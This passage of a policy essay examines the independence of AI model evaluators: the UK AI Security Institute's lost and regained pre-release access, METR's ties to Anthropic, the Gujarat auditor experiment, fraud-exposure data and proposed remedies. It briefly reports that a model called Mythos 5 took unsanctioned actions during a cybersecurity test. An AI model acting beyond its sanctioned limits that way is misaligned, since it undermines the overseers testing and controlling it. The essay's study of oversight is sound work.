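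The public responses were mild. The Cabinet Office said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Anthropic had already said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible.

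The timing looked suspicious because, four weeks before the release, the institute had published its report on the attacks that an earlier model, Mythos 5, made during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. A developer that wanted to punish an evaluator for an embarrassing report might well withhold its next model.

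A better explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report, and Anthropic declined to comment. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

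The official's account doesn't fully fit Jones's report that the institute had tested OpenAI's Astra model around the start of September. Either the policy had exceptions or OpenAI had not followed it. Still, there is no direct evidence of retaliation, and the White House's request makes retaliation a less likely explanation.

On 12 October, the British government announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access to models, after the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for it. Asked whether the access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. The institute then tested Mythos 5.2 before its release in November.

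The dispute is therefore weak evidence that developers punish critical evaluators, but good evidence that access is fragile. The institute regained access in about six weeks with a minister's help. A private evaluator has no minister to lobby for it, and if a developer stopped inviting it after a critical report, it might never find out why. Other evaluators would probably suspect that the report was the reason, and might be more cautious about criticizing developers in their own reports.

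### Whether METR can check Anthropic

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority over it.

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors, and estimates that METR's free tokens are worth millions of dollars.

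The funding argument concerns an indirect link between METR and Anthropic. METR recently received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder, had paid for that programme. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

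METR has only about 35 employees, whereas Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, so Gyges thinks METR's staff will know they have to "play nice".

METR's record is the best reply to the concern that evaluators mainly want to please the companies they review. In October, METR criticised Anthropic's risk report in a review that Anthropic could have vetoed, and in November it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left out both the criticism and the disclosure.

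METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it undertakes to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. According to the policy, as quoted by Bak-Coleman, METR writes down the details of each conflict and asks whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. This is a sensible test, but METR applies it to itself. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would be cheap and would answer much of the criticism if the review was favorable.

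The complaint about staff numbers is only partly convincing. A small team can examine one claim thoroughly, even if it can't watch everything Anthropic does. METR had the equivalent of a few full-time staff when it found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's arguments.

No release depended on METR's published criticism, so its record doesn't resolve the complaint about authority. Nobody knows what would happen if METR took an unresolved doubt to a regulator a few days before a major launch. Gyges gives outsiders good reasons to be wary of METR, but doesn't show that METR's ties have changed any of its findings.

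### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator and randomly selected 233 of 473 plants for new rules, while the other 240 continued as before. The experiment lasted two years and changed three things:

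- **Assignment.** Plants no longer chose their auditors, who were instead allocated at random.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool rather than a fee from the plant.
- **Checking.** Independent technical staff repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common type of air pollution. The independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer rely on a false report.

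The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that the way auditors get their work affects their honesty. AI developers also choose their evaluators, and sometimes pay them, which could create the same temptation. The effect is much less likely to be the same size among AI evaluators. The auditors in Gujarat often misreported a number, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators do this. AI evaluators are more likely to use reassuring language or say nothing to outsiders.

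The checks used in Gujarat would also be harder to copy for AI models. There, a second team could measure the pollution from the same chimney and see whether the first had told the truth, but nobody can directly measure whether a model would give serious help with a biological weapon. A second team with better access could look for dangers the first missed, but a clean result from both would not prove the model safe. It would be easier to check whether the first evaluator had described its access honestly.

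The main comparison also doesn't show which of the changes mattered most, because the plants received them as a package. A legislature that adopted pooled funding but let developers keep choosing their evaluators might get only a small part of the benefit. The reports in Gujarat went to a regulator with power over the plants, whereas many AI authorities lack such power over developers.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

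Dyck and colleagues found that auditors expose little corporate fraud. Of the 216 alleged frauds they examined at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, employees exposed 17%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

Of the employees who exposed fraud and were publicly named, 82% said that the company had fired them, that they had quit under duress or that their responsibilities had changed significantly. Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to come forward. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries.

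The study supports the view that AI whistleblowers need protection, and that giving auditors a duty to report may achieve little if their incentives stay the same. The very small number of Section 10A reports is consistent with this, although it has other explanations. But the study includes only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show how often auditors, or anyone else, knew of a fraud and kept quiet.

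Cash rewards would be hard to adapt to inconclusive evaluations. In healthcare, the government can pay a whistleblower out of the money it recovers. After an inconclusive evaluation there is usually no money to recover, and a fixed reward for each warning would encourage worthless ones. Legislators could more sensibly compensate people who lose their jobs after a justified report.

### The Forum's conditions

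On 18 September 2026, the same day that Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on embedded evaluation with more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. Frontier developers should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
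- Developers should embed several evaluators with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak directly to the developer's board and publish after a time-limited redaction process.
- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues even if the developer dislikes their findings.
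- Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the developer's highly privileged employees.

These conditions address most of the pressures on evaluators. Having several evaluators would make it harder for a developer to get rid of one critic without the others noticing. The condition on business ties could exclude some current evaluators, possibly including Accenture if it does significant other business with Anthropic.

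Anthropic accepts part of this, saying that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But the letter is only a request to developers. It doesn't explain how to stop a developer from quietly choosing another evaluator next time, or mention taking a concern to a regulator. Several signatories work for evaluators and would benefit from the conditions, although this doesn't make the conditions wrong.

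### Pooled funding, random assignment and immunity

With pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund and an independent body would pay the evaluators, so an evaluator would no longer lose its fee by annoying one developer. The money exists, since Anthropic's planned investment alone averages at least $200 million a year. However, developers would still supply the whole fund, and unless a law required them to contribute, they could threaten to stop. The fund also wouldn't protect an evaluator's access if developers still decided which evaluators to admit.

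Random assignment would prevent developers from dropping evaluators who criticise them or choosing lenient ones. If an authority chose at random among three qualified teams, a team that had just criticised a developer would still have a one in three chance of the next job, the same as a lenient team. But there may be only a few teams that can test for biological weapons risk, and a new team needs time to learn how a developer works. An authority could make this learning less frequent by assigning each team for a year or two rather than for a single model. Developers should be able to object to a team for a stated reason, such as a tie to a competitor, but not to reject every team they dislike.

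Legal immunity would be the easiest of these remedies to adopt. A statute could protect evaluators and their staff from lawsuits when they notify a named authority in good faith, whatever their contract says. The statute need not protect someone who publishes a dangerous method or knowingly lies. British auditors already have similar protection when they report to their regulator. Immunity would give evaluators the confidence to report, but developers could still stop working with them afterwards.

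### Mandatory access

A law that required developers to admit evaluators would remove the threat of exclusion only if it also stopped developers from replacing a strict evaluator with a lenient one. Requiring every developer to have an outside evaluation is not enough. Illinois will require an annual audit and the EU Code normally requires signatories to use external evaluators, but both let the developer choose which qualified organisation to use.

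The law should therefore also protect individual evaluators. An authority could keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign them to evaluations. A developer could end an evaluation early only for serious misconduct, such as leaking a model's weights, and would have to give the authority its reasons. Evaluators would then have almost no chance of being excluded for escalating a doubt, and no public-spirited reason to keep quiet.

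Mandatory access would let more people see unreleased models, which increases the risk of theft, and would make a poor evaluator harder to remove. Both are reasons to accredit evaluators first. National laws also have limits, as the British dispute shows. The UK could make testing by its institute a condition of selling a model there, but if the US government forbade a developer to share the model, the developer would have to stay out of the British market.

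If access remains voluntary, evaluators with a duty to escalate would probably lose some of it, especially at the developers with the most to hide. A legislature that requires evaluators to notify an authority should therefore at the same time require developers to admit them, or limit the duty to evaluations that developers already have to arrange.

### What the ten-day evaluator can do now

The evaluator in the hypothetical case has none of these protections, but it can reduce its incentive to stay silent. Before signing a contract, it could publish a policy of disclosing what access it had after every test and, where its contract allows, notifying an authority under stated conditions. The developer would then know what to expect and couldn't reasonably treat a notice as a personal attack. If other evaluators adopted the same policy, the developer would gain less by switching evaluators,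 although competing evaluators should take legal advice before agreeing on shared terms.

Within the evaluator, the manager who hopes to win the next contract should not decide whether to escalate. A board member with no stake in the contract could decide instead, after reading the researchers' own account of what they could not check. Anyone discussing a job with the developer should leave the project.

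The evaluator should also consider how much it would lose if the developer never invited it back. Once a later model is released, the evaluator could regain ordinary user access by opening an account, so it would mainly lose the short period of testing before each release. That loss is real but much smaller than what METR would lose at Anthropic, and it is a weak reason to keep quiet about a possible biological weapons risk.
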